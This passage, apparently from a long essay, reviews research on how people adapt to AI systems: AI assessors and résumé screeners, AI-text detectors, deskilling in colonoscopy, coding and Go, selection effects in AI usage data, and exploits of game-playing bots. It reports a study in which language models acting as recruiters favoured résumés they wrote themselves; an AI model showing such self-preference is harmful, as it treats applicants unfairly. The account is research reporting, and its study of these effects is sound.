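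Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (*AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2025) tested the effect of such guesses in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess them. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI rated their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person.

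In another experiment, some people described themselves without any assessment. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Expecting a human assessor raised the score, but expecting an AI raised it more than twice as much.

These differences are small, but they could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people with an analytical score above 6, 27% of participants would pass when they expected an AI to assess them but not when they expected a human. Goergen and colleagues found similar patterns with other cut-offs. Some of the 27% might have moved above the cut-off even if the assessor had stayed the same, since people don't answer a questionnaire exactly the same way twice.

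The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. Participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each quality described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they joined a research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked the analytical qualities higher.

In a later version of the experiment, some participants first wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then described themselves much as people did for a human assessor. This is good evidence that a belief about AI caused people to describe themselves differently. But the experiments didn't test whether real hiring systems undervalue intuition, so the weakness that applicants adapted to may not exist.

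At least some AI models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several language models write their own versions. When the same models acted as recruiters, most preferred their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

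An applicant who only tries to sound more analytical would miss this weakness. It would also be hard to exploit reliably, since applicants seldom know which model an employer uses. The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Writing in fear of a false flag

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A detector gives a false flag when it attributes a person's own writing to AI. At some universities, a score above a set threshold may lead to disciplinary action, according to Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*.

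Honest writers have had good reason to worry that AI detectors would flag their work. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Schnell adds that this result does not necessarily apply to current detectors.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. The rate of false flags on human writing ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The same edits raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others. A student who doesn't know which detector her university uses therefore can't tell whether polishing her English will make a false flag more or less likely.

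Some common fears about AI detectors do have a basis. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, outside science and engineering, writing with more academic vocabulary and longer words tended to get higher AI scores on two commercial detectors. Techdirt (2026) describes a schoolchild whose own essay scored 18% AI. The child spent an afternoon removing words and testing sentences, and the score dropped to zero when "devoid" was changed to "without". The child's parent, who wrote the article, says the lesson was to use simpler words and not sound too good.

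The detector did react to that word, but the child may not have been in danger. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, says scores of 20% or lower are less reliable and that schools should not punish a student because of a score alone. The child may have used a different detector, but a careful teacher would probably have ignored a score of 18%.

Other students take precautions before anyone accuses them. To Vima interviewed a 16-year-old who runs his honest essays through a detector before handing them in. A friend had needed to show a teacher the editing history of a document to clear himself. These accounts show that some honest writers adapt, but not how many do.

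Even a good detector can give students some reason to worry. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest essays at random, a student who hands in 30 essays has a 26% chance of at least one false flag. But if clearing her name takes 20 hours, the average loss is only 12 minutes per essay, so spending an afternoon simplifying each one would take far more time than it saved. More caution makes sense if a false flag could end her degree.

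Keeping drafts is an easier precaution than changing how one writes. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends using records of the writing process, such as keystroke logs, as evidence alongside a detector's result. If a school requires these records from everyone, students lose some privacy.

Better detectors may not be enough to reassure students. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a university teacher finds one newer detector useful. But the teacher also reports that an unprecedented number of students dropped the course in the first week, after hearing the policy on AI misuse. The teacher thinks many left because they were tempted to use AI. Some may have been honest students who feared being wrongly flagged, but we can't tell from the number of dropouts how many left for each reason.

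### Making the system harder to game

Institutions can also build systems that account for how people change their behaviour. Hardt and colleagues developed learning methods that predict how people will respond to a rule and choose a rule that stays accurate after they respond. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little.

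Milli and colleagues object that this robustness also burdens honest people. An employer who raises the threshold to stop Carl makes Ana work harder and loses Ben. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) partly answers this objection with a training method that lets designers trade some accuracy for better outcomes for the people the system judges. But the institution still decides how much accuracy to give up, and it may have little reason to give up any. Turnitin describes such a choice when it says that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing.

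The trade-off is less severe when designers can fix the weakness itself. A speech recogniser that makes fewer errors with Black speakers also gives them less reason to change how they talk. Xu and colleagues reduced the models' preference for résumés the models had generated themselves over human-written ones by 17% to 63%. One of their two methods was simply to tell the model to ignore a résumé's origin and judge its content.

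If the weakness is imaginary, an employer can help by explaining what the system measures. This could also help unqualified applicants game the system, which is why some institutions keep their rules secret. But Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can often work out a secret rule from its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

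## Skill: does adapting to a machine make people worse at the task?

A caller who changes her speech for a phone system makes an effort on every call, but she can presumably still talk as she did before. Adapting to a machine for months or years might change what people can do. Skill here means how well someone does a task without the machine, or against human opponents. A bad result doesn't prove that someone has lost skill. Kasparov may have lost points against Deep Blue by playing unfamiliar openings, but they didn't make him a worse chess player.

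### Three ways a machine can change a skill

People who argue about AI and skill often confuse three processes. People can practise things that work only against the machine, as Pelrine did with the cyclic attack. They can stop practising the work they hand over to it. They can also learn from it, such as by studying its moves or asking it for explanations.

| What the person does | Results with or against the machine | Results without it, or against people |
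|---|---|---|
| Practises what works only against the machine | Improve | Stay the same, improve more slowly or get worse |
| Hands work over | Good while the machine is available | Get worse on the work handed over |
| Learns from the machine | Improve | Improve |

The same Go player might learn better openings from KataGo, stop working out endgames for herself and spend her weekends practising cyclic attacks. Her results against people would show only the combined effect of all three.

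A skill can also lose its value while the person still has it. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess, in games between engines and in "centaur" chess, where a person and an engine play as a team. They concluded that adopting AI makes people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete.

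### Practising what works only against a machine

There is almost no direct evidence on whether adapting to a machine makes people worse at the task. No published study seems to have measured whether people who practise a method that works only against machines get worse against people. Even for Pelrine, the reported results are from his games against programs.

Specialised practice probably slows people's improvement more often than it makes them worse. Suppose a Go player studies for ten hours a week and spends two of them on cyclic attacks, which are of little use against people. She would get worse only if the other eight hours were too few to maintain her level, or if habits from the cyclic attacks carried over into her other games.

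The closest evidence on this question comes from research on people who trained against chess computers. The computers spread in Western Europe from 1977 but became widely available in the Soviet Union and its successor states only after 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate how access to a computer changed players' tournament results. Their working paper covers more than 50,000 players, while the published version uses over 500,000 games by over 20,000 players.

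Players with access to the computers improved, and those with few local tournaments to practise in improved most. Only players weaker than the computers of their time benefited. Early computers gave better practice to people playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. People seem to have got better at whatever the computers let them practise.

Players with access to computers also became worse at taking advantage of a human opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that machines don't make the mistakes people make when they lose concentration, so players who trained against machines had less practice in spotting them. These players also entered fewer tournaments, so they may simply have met fewer humans who blundered.

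This loss was small enough that overall results still improved. But the study measured whether people had access to a chess computer, not how they used it. It treats a player who repeatedly exploited the horizon effect, the machine's inability to see past its search depth, the same as one who played normal chess against it, though the first might have gained much less.

### Habits formed for a machine

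A method people practise against a machine could do more harm if they kept using it elsewhere without meaning to. The best controlled evidence that such changes can last comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make offers. These participants changed their choices to teach it to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit. The change persisted when they played again later, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University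 in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), gives a clearer idea of what the choice cost people. In its first experiment, participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but responded to higher offers in much the same way. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore meant a one in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, an average loss of less than a cent. People might not have kept up the change for so long if it had been expensive.

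Treiman and colleagues describe the lasting change as a habit. Participants may also have decided during the first session that an offer of $2 out of $10 was insulting and kept that view. Kool, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

These participants wanted to influence how a future AI would behave, not to exploit or avoid a weakness. Accepting or rejecting an offer also takes no skill, so the experiments could not have detected a loss of skill. But they do suggest that people can keep behaving in a way they adopted for a machine after the reason for it has gone.

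Behaviour towards a machine can also carry over to people. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Everyone played the first ten rounds against a simple program, though the researchers told half of them it was a person. Each participant then played with a new partner, who was a real person.

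In the first of the two experiments, people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less than those who thought they were playing a person. When they then played with a human partner, their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other group. Both members of each new pair had been through the same first stage, so two uncooperative players could have made each other less cooperative. The second experiment mixed the pairs as a stricter test. Across the two experiments, Harrell and Traeger report that the lower cooperation carried over to human partners.

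Some of the programs cooperated in every round. A player can exploit such a program by always defecting, and people who thought it was a bot became more willing to do this over time. But the carry-over to human partners was not detectably larger after playing this bot than after playing the others. People who had played an always-cooperating partner, whether they thought it was a bot or a human, cooperated more afterwards than those whose partner had chosen at random. So the experiment gives no sign that exploiting a machine that always cooperates makes people treat others especially badly.

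### Losing practice: colonoscopy

Much of the concern about AI and skill comes from a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. An AI system can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is equivalent to about one patient in 17 having an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

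The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually lucky first three months will tend to do worse in the next three. This effect doesn't easily explain the overall fall, though, unless the centres joined the study because their rates were high.

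Other explanations are harder to rule out. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the results. The doctors may also have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

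A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't need a laboratory test.

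| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. Some of that gain remained afterwards, but most of the remainder disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination, because some doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, with three of them doing better afterwards and three doing worse.

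The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they mostly ignored it, they would have missed little practice.

The studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less actively when working without them, then recover after giving up AI entirely. The decline would then reflect a habit formed around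 AI more than a loss of ability.

### Learning a new skill with AI

AI may stop beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

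The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about three quarters of a standard deviation. They did not finish significantly faster, although all of them completed both tasks and four people in the other group didn't. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

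The screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
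| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so telling everyone to work that way might not raise their scores as much.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that half of the AI users spent much of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Without them, the AI group was 25% faster. He also objects that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model even then. A better model would probably save more time, but people wouldn't necessarily learn more. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, since they don't have to think through as many questions.

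Goedecke's strongest objection is that people who work faster can do more tasks. If a programmer learns only 75% as much from each task, she needs to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The extra tasks make up the difference only if they teach her something new. But Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand.

In other experiments, AI has both harmed and helped learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later.

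How people used the AI may explain much of the difference. In the 1,222-person trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, people who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. But the researchers randomised who could use AI, not how they used it, so these comparisons have the same problem as Shen and Tamkin's six groups.

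In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The help may have held them back, or people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for it.

The colonoscopy studies and Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured what happens when people rely on AI, not what happens when they adapt to its weaknesses. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could write complete, correct code for both tasks, so participants had no failure to avoid. The doctors had a tool that marked growths, and nobody recorded whether they had learned which growths it missed.

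### Learning from the machine

Go is well suited to studying how people learn from AI, because professionals now train with programs much stronger than themselves and records of their games go back decades. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, summarise earlier research that linked AI in board games to better moves and more new ideas. They then examine whether professionals now play more complicated positions.

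They measure what they call tension, meaning how strongly the fate of one part of the board depends on the others:

1. KataGo estimates who will end up controlling each point on the board.
2. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point and see how KataGo's estimates change. They repeat this with several different stones.
3. They link groups of stones to each other and to contested areas. A link is stronger if the estimates for its two ends tend to change together and they are close to each other.
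4. They put the links in a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue, a number that is high when many parts of the board are strongly connected.

Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and stayed above its old level. Professionals now play with nearly as much tension as Leela Zero. They seem more willing than earlier players to leave several fights unsettled at once instead of simplifying.

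The rise in tension among professionals is evidence that their style changed, but not that they became more skilful. Among amateurs, tension is highest in beginners' games, because beginners get into messy local fights, and it falls as players improve. Cerioli and colleagues use this to argue that the rise among professionals can't come from general improvement alone. It also means that higher tension is a poor measure of skill. People's error rates still rise as unsettled fights build up, while engines' error rates seem to stay low.

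It is harder to credit AI for the whole change because the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues link it to an earlier generation of Go programs, but there was no comparison group of professionals who went without programs. The sharper rise after 2016 fits their explanation better.

Learning from the same programs may also make players more alike. Cerioli and colleagues cite research in which players converged on fewer patterns after AI arrived, and other research in which professional openings changed quickly after AlphaGo and then settled. Players can become more alike even while they adopt more new ideas. If every professional adopts the same new opening, it is new compared with past play but leaves less variety among current players.

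Chess computers seem to have had the opposite effect. *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, a seminar paper, reports that players with access to these computers used a wider range of moves and tried new strategies in important games. The early computers mainly served as opponents, so people could try an idea and see how the machine replied. A modern Go program can also recommend the best move in any position, so everyone can copy the same answer. This may account for the difference, but no study has tested it.

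### When avoiding a weakness keeps people in practice

People who do a task themselves because an AI does it badly might keep skills that would weaken if they relied on the AI. The office worker who summarises her own data logs still reads them. If she had a model that could handle a full log, she might stop reading them and get slower at spotting an odd entry.

Even poor knowledge of a model's weakness can give people more practice at the task. In the hospital example, a doctor who knew only that the model did badly with young patients spent five extra hours on cases the model would have got right. But she decided 30 cases herself instead of 10, so she got three times as much practice.

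What a person practises also matters. A doctor who sees only unusual cases may gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary patient looks like, and so judge the unusual ones less well. Some workarounds replace the original skill with another. The university employee who wrote a script so that Copilot could answer questions about a staff fund was practising programming rather than reading accounts.

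Shen and Tamkin's results give some indirect support to the idea that a model's failures can keep people in practice. People who asked the assistant only about concepts ran into many errors, fixed them alone and did fairly well on the quiz, while those who kept taking their errors back to the assistant scored lowest. A model's mistakes may therefore preserve skill only if people work through them on their own.

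Long-term data suggest something similar. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It distinguishes between using AI instead of practising and using it alongside practice. Among most users, a pattern in practice records that may reflect AI use was associated with slower skill growth, but this was not the case among users linked to two major student competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better results without AI.

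The study attributes this to selection, since contests that ban AI screen out people who had AI do their practice instead of continuing to learn. Asking only successful programmers how AI affected their skill would therefore give too positive a picture. But the people in the study were choosing how to practise, and probably few were working around a particular weakness in the AI.

### How to isolate the effect of adaptation

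To find out whether avoiding a weakness changes skill, researchers would have to separate it from the effect of having AI at all. They could assign people at random to do the same work for several weeks under one of four conditions:

- no AI
- an AI that does the whole task well
- an AI that fails on one recognisable kind of case, which participants know about
- an AI that fails just as often, but at random

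Comparing the group with a reliable AI to the group with no AI would show the effect of relying on it. Comparing the group whose AI fails predictably to the group whose AI fails at random would show the effect of working around a weakness, since both AIs would be equally accurate. Researchers already planted failures in the assembly-line game with Marvin, so this design is feasible. Everyone should take tests without AI before the study, straight afterwards and some weeks later. The tests should score the cases where the AI fails separately from the rest, because people might stay good at those and get worse at everything else.

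A study of how exploiting a machine's weaknesses affects skill could recruit Go players from clubs. One group would practise cyclic attacks against KataGo, another would play normal games against it, and a third would play normal games against people for the same number of hours. All three groups would then play against strangers. The first two groups would have trained against the same opponent, so any difference between them would come from what they practised.

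The effect may be smaller than the one Shen and Tamkin found, because players would give up only part of their normal practice. An 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large would require about 115 people in each group, compared with the 26 in their study. The three Go groups would then need about 345 players in total, and a third of them would have to spend weeks practising an attack that hardly ever works on a person.

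## Measurement: how adaptation hides weaknesses, and when it reveals them

People who keep hard tasks away from a model may stay in practice, but they also change the evidence about how well the model works. A company that wants to know how often its model fails will usually look at records of the tasks its staff gave the model. Those records leave out every task that someone held back because they expected a bad answer.

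### How a failure rate can fall without any improvement

Suppose a company's staff have 100 tasks. The model fails on 5% of the 80 ordinary ones and half of the 20 hard ones, for an overall failure rate of 14%. The staff learn which tasks are hard and start doing 18 of them by hand. The model now gets 82 tasks and fails on about five, so the recorded failure rate drops to 6%, although nobody has changed the model.

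The records can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a new version fails on only a fifth of the 20 hard tasks, and the staff hear about this and start giving it all 20 again.

| Situation | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | Failures | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff bring everything | 80 | 20 | 14 | 14% |
| Staff hold back 18 hard tasks | 80 | 2 | 5 | 6% |
| Better model, staff bring everything | 80 | 20 | 8 | 8% |

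The recorded rate rises from 6% to 8%, although the new version is better at the hard tasks and no worse at the others.

Counting the hard tasks separately would help, but with only two in every hundred, the evidence builds up slowly. The two that staff still bring to the model may also not be typical. Suppose the model always fails on ten of the twenty hard tasks and always succeeds on the other ten, and the staff can roughly tell which are which. They would bring two that it can do. An analyst who saw no failures on hard tasks, and knew that they made up a fifth of the work, would estimate the overall failure rate at 4%.

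Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can see. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of programs that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Courts learn this only about defendants a judge released, and the judge may have relied on information that isn't in the records.

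According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. They showed that relying on the outcomes of existing human decisions can limit what anyone learns about other possible decisions. Medical researchers had studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. If doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, the results from those patients can make a cheaper test look more or less accurate than it is.

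A common statistical remedy gives extra weight to the kinds of case that are rare in the records, but it works only if every kind has some chance of appearing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that people find easiest to screen out never appear. If the staff held back all 20 hard tasks, reweighting the other 80 would not show how often the model fails on the hard ones.

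A company can run its model on a task that someone chose to do herself and compare the two answers. A court can't fill the gaps in its records this way, because nobody would release a defendant who seemed dangerous just to find out what they would do.

### What people bring to Claude

AI developers face the same problem with their own usage data. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed two million records from one week in November 2025. Half were conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and half came through the API that businesses use to build Claude models into their own software. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

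Through the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and a line fitted to the data crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and Appel and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

In its summary of the report, Anthropic (2026) compares these figures with a controlled test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the records, succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours. METR gives models a fixed set of tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own. Appel and colleagues warn that if people avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the success rate in the records overstates what it could do across all possible tasks. They add that a better model might not score higher on their measure, because people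 may give it harder work.

Nobody knows how much of the gap between two hours and 19 hours comes from this selection. People on Claude.ai can also split a task into steps and correct mistakes as they go, which would raise success even if they brought tasks at random. Claude's judgments may also be inaccurate. If it thought tasks took people twice as long as they do, the API figure of 3.5 hours would fall to 1.75, slightly below METR's. Appel and colleagues compared the judgments on Claude.ai conversations with a researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts, and describe the measures as right in direction but not exact.

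Users also get better at choosing tasks. A later report by Anthropic (March 2026) found that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. They may have learned to write better prompts or learned what not to ask. Either would raise the recorded success rate without any change in the model.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR ran into a selection effect that probably made AI look less useful than it was. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that it would change the design because the new results were unreliable.

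The ten developers who took part in both experiments now needed 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These figures leave out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to join the experiment.

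Random assignment can't correct for this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned. Suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time on 40 but makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 20% of the time overall. If developers hold back 30 of those 40 tasks, the measured saving on the remaining 70 will be about 7%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. This makes the comparison less reliable, because the two groups of finished tasks no longer contain the same mix of work. If developers mostly gave up on long tasks, the tasks they finished without AI would be unusually short, and working with AI would look slower than it is.

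METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That is plausible, but selection was not the only problem. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some developers said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, to make use of the AI's strengths. Even an accurate measure of the time saved per task would not capture the effect of that choice.

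The developers and Claude's users both chose whichever method suited each task. Anthropic's records contain the tasks people thought suitable for AI, so they probably make AI look more capable than it is. METR needed the developers to do some tasks of this kind without AI, which they were unwilling to do.

### Faults that nobody reports

Someone who has found a way round a problem has little reason to report it to the developer, so reports may not make up for the failures that usage records miss. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, measured how rarely people report such problems. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or absent information, and 28 were errors.

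A nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving: getting round a problem without addressing its cause. Her patients got clean beds, but whoever was responsible for the linen supply didn't hear about the shortage, and the other unit now had less linen.

Nurses dealt with 93% of problems in this way. Tucker and Edmondson set a low standard for doing more, counting any attempt to draw attention to the problem.

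On average, coping with failures took 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The nurses worked hard, and many stayed on unpaid after their shifts. But they had hardly any spare time, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. Seven out of nine said they felt gratified when they got round an obstacle. A successful fix also let the nurse get on with her work, which removed the immediate pressure to do anything else about the problem. Tucker and Edmondson had mostly picked hospitals known for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may do no better.

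The office worker who summarises her data logs has similar incentives. Suppose a useful report about the model's trouble with long logs would take her 40 minutes to write, while summarising this week's log takes 20. If 50 colleagues each summarise one log a week, they spend nearly 17 hours a week between them, so a report that led to a fix could save far more time than it took to write. But she would save only 20 minutes a week herself, and she can't be sure anyone will act on the report.

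There seems to be no comparable count of how often people report the AI faults they work around. The university employee's script for Copilot shows how a fault can go unnoticed, since colleagues who asked about the finished reports would never have run into the model's limit on long logs. The closest recent evidence is Mehtiyev and colleagues' study, in which coding agents never corrected the outdated instruction files.

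### Go ratings and known tricks

Adaptation can distort measures of people too. People who described themselves as more analytical because they expected an AI assessor changed what the assessor measured. In online Go, the concern is that players could gain rank by beating programs with a trick.

A rating system counts a win over a strong opponent as evidence of strength. Suppose a player uses a known trick to beat a program 90% of the time, and the program's rating stays at 2500 because it plays thousands of other games. In Elo, the usual rating system in chess, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. If she plays only this program, her rating will climb towards 2880, even if she plays at a 1500 level against people.

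When the first attack on KataGo appeared in 2022, a user of OGS, the Online Go Server, asked in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022) whether ranks there were about to inflate. The user withdrew the warning after others pointed out that OGS doesn't offer the computer scoring rules that the passing trick depended on.

The cyclic attack, which worked under ordinary rules, revived the question. Someone joked about opening a new account to see how fast it could reach 9 dan, the highest rank. Users worked out the method from the published games, and one of them beat a KataGo program on the site AI-Sensei (*Potential rank inflation on OGS*). That program searched only 50 positions per move, probably too few for superhuman play. Others seemed to be using the attack on Fox, another Go server, and one user predicted "a mess in ratings" (*Potential rank inflation on OGS*). Nobody in the discussion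 gave figures for how much any ratings had changed.

Someone had already cheated this way on OGS, though with a different trick. A former moderator recalled in the same discussion that, a couple of years earlier, a cheat had learned how to make a program pass too soon and used the trick on several accounts. The moderator didn't say how many ranks the cheat gained.

In *Ranking system is BROKEN*, a later dispute about a gap in the rating system, OGS users examined games in which a strong player rose quickly by giving a beginner-level program nine stones on a small 9-by-9 board and beating it. OGS treated this as a handicap of about 52 ranks, which made each win look impressive. One user suspected the trouble began when OGS removed a limit on handicaps in rated games. Another tried the server's rating calculator and found that such a win should earn a strong player very little, so the cause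 remained unclear.

The users also argued about whether using a recipe to beat a program is cheating. One thought that a program with such an obvious flaw deserves to lose its rating, as a person would. Another replied that bans on exploits are meant to protect the ratings, which should reflect skill at Go and not knowledge of a recipe. The case for a ban seems stronger, because the server also uses ratings to pair people with each other, and a player with an inflated rating will have a series of bad games, as will her next opponents.

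A program's unstable rating is not good evidence that people are exploiting it. In *Bot's rank fluctuations*, a user simulated a program that played each game at one of two strengths, ten ranks apart, chosen by a coin toss. Its rating became more volatile without anyone exploiting it, though the effect built up slowly over thousands of games.

Chess programs can have an even simpler flaw, which is always playing the same move in the same position. *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, a post by a user of the chess site Lichess, describes one such program. The user found a winning line against it on the second attempt and could then repeat it at will, but did so only in unrated games. The post therefore shows that people could inflate their ratings this way, but it doesn't show that anyone has.

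Choosing the program's openings at random prevents the easiest version of this trick. Servers can also refuse to rate suspicious results. *OGS has a new Glicko-2 based rating system!* (2017) announced that games against programs would not count if they ended in a timeout. A server could stop rating all games against programs, but newcomers would then lose a way to find their level without playing one-sided matches against people.

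### How exploits bring weaknesses to light

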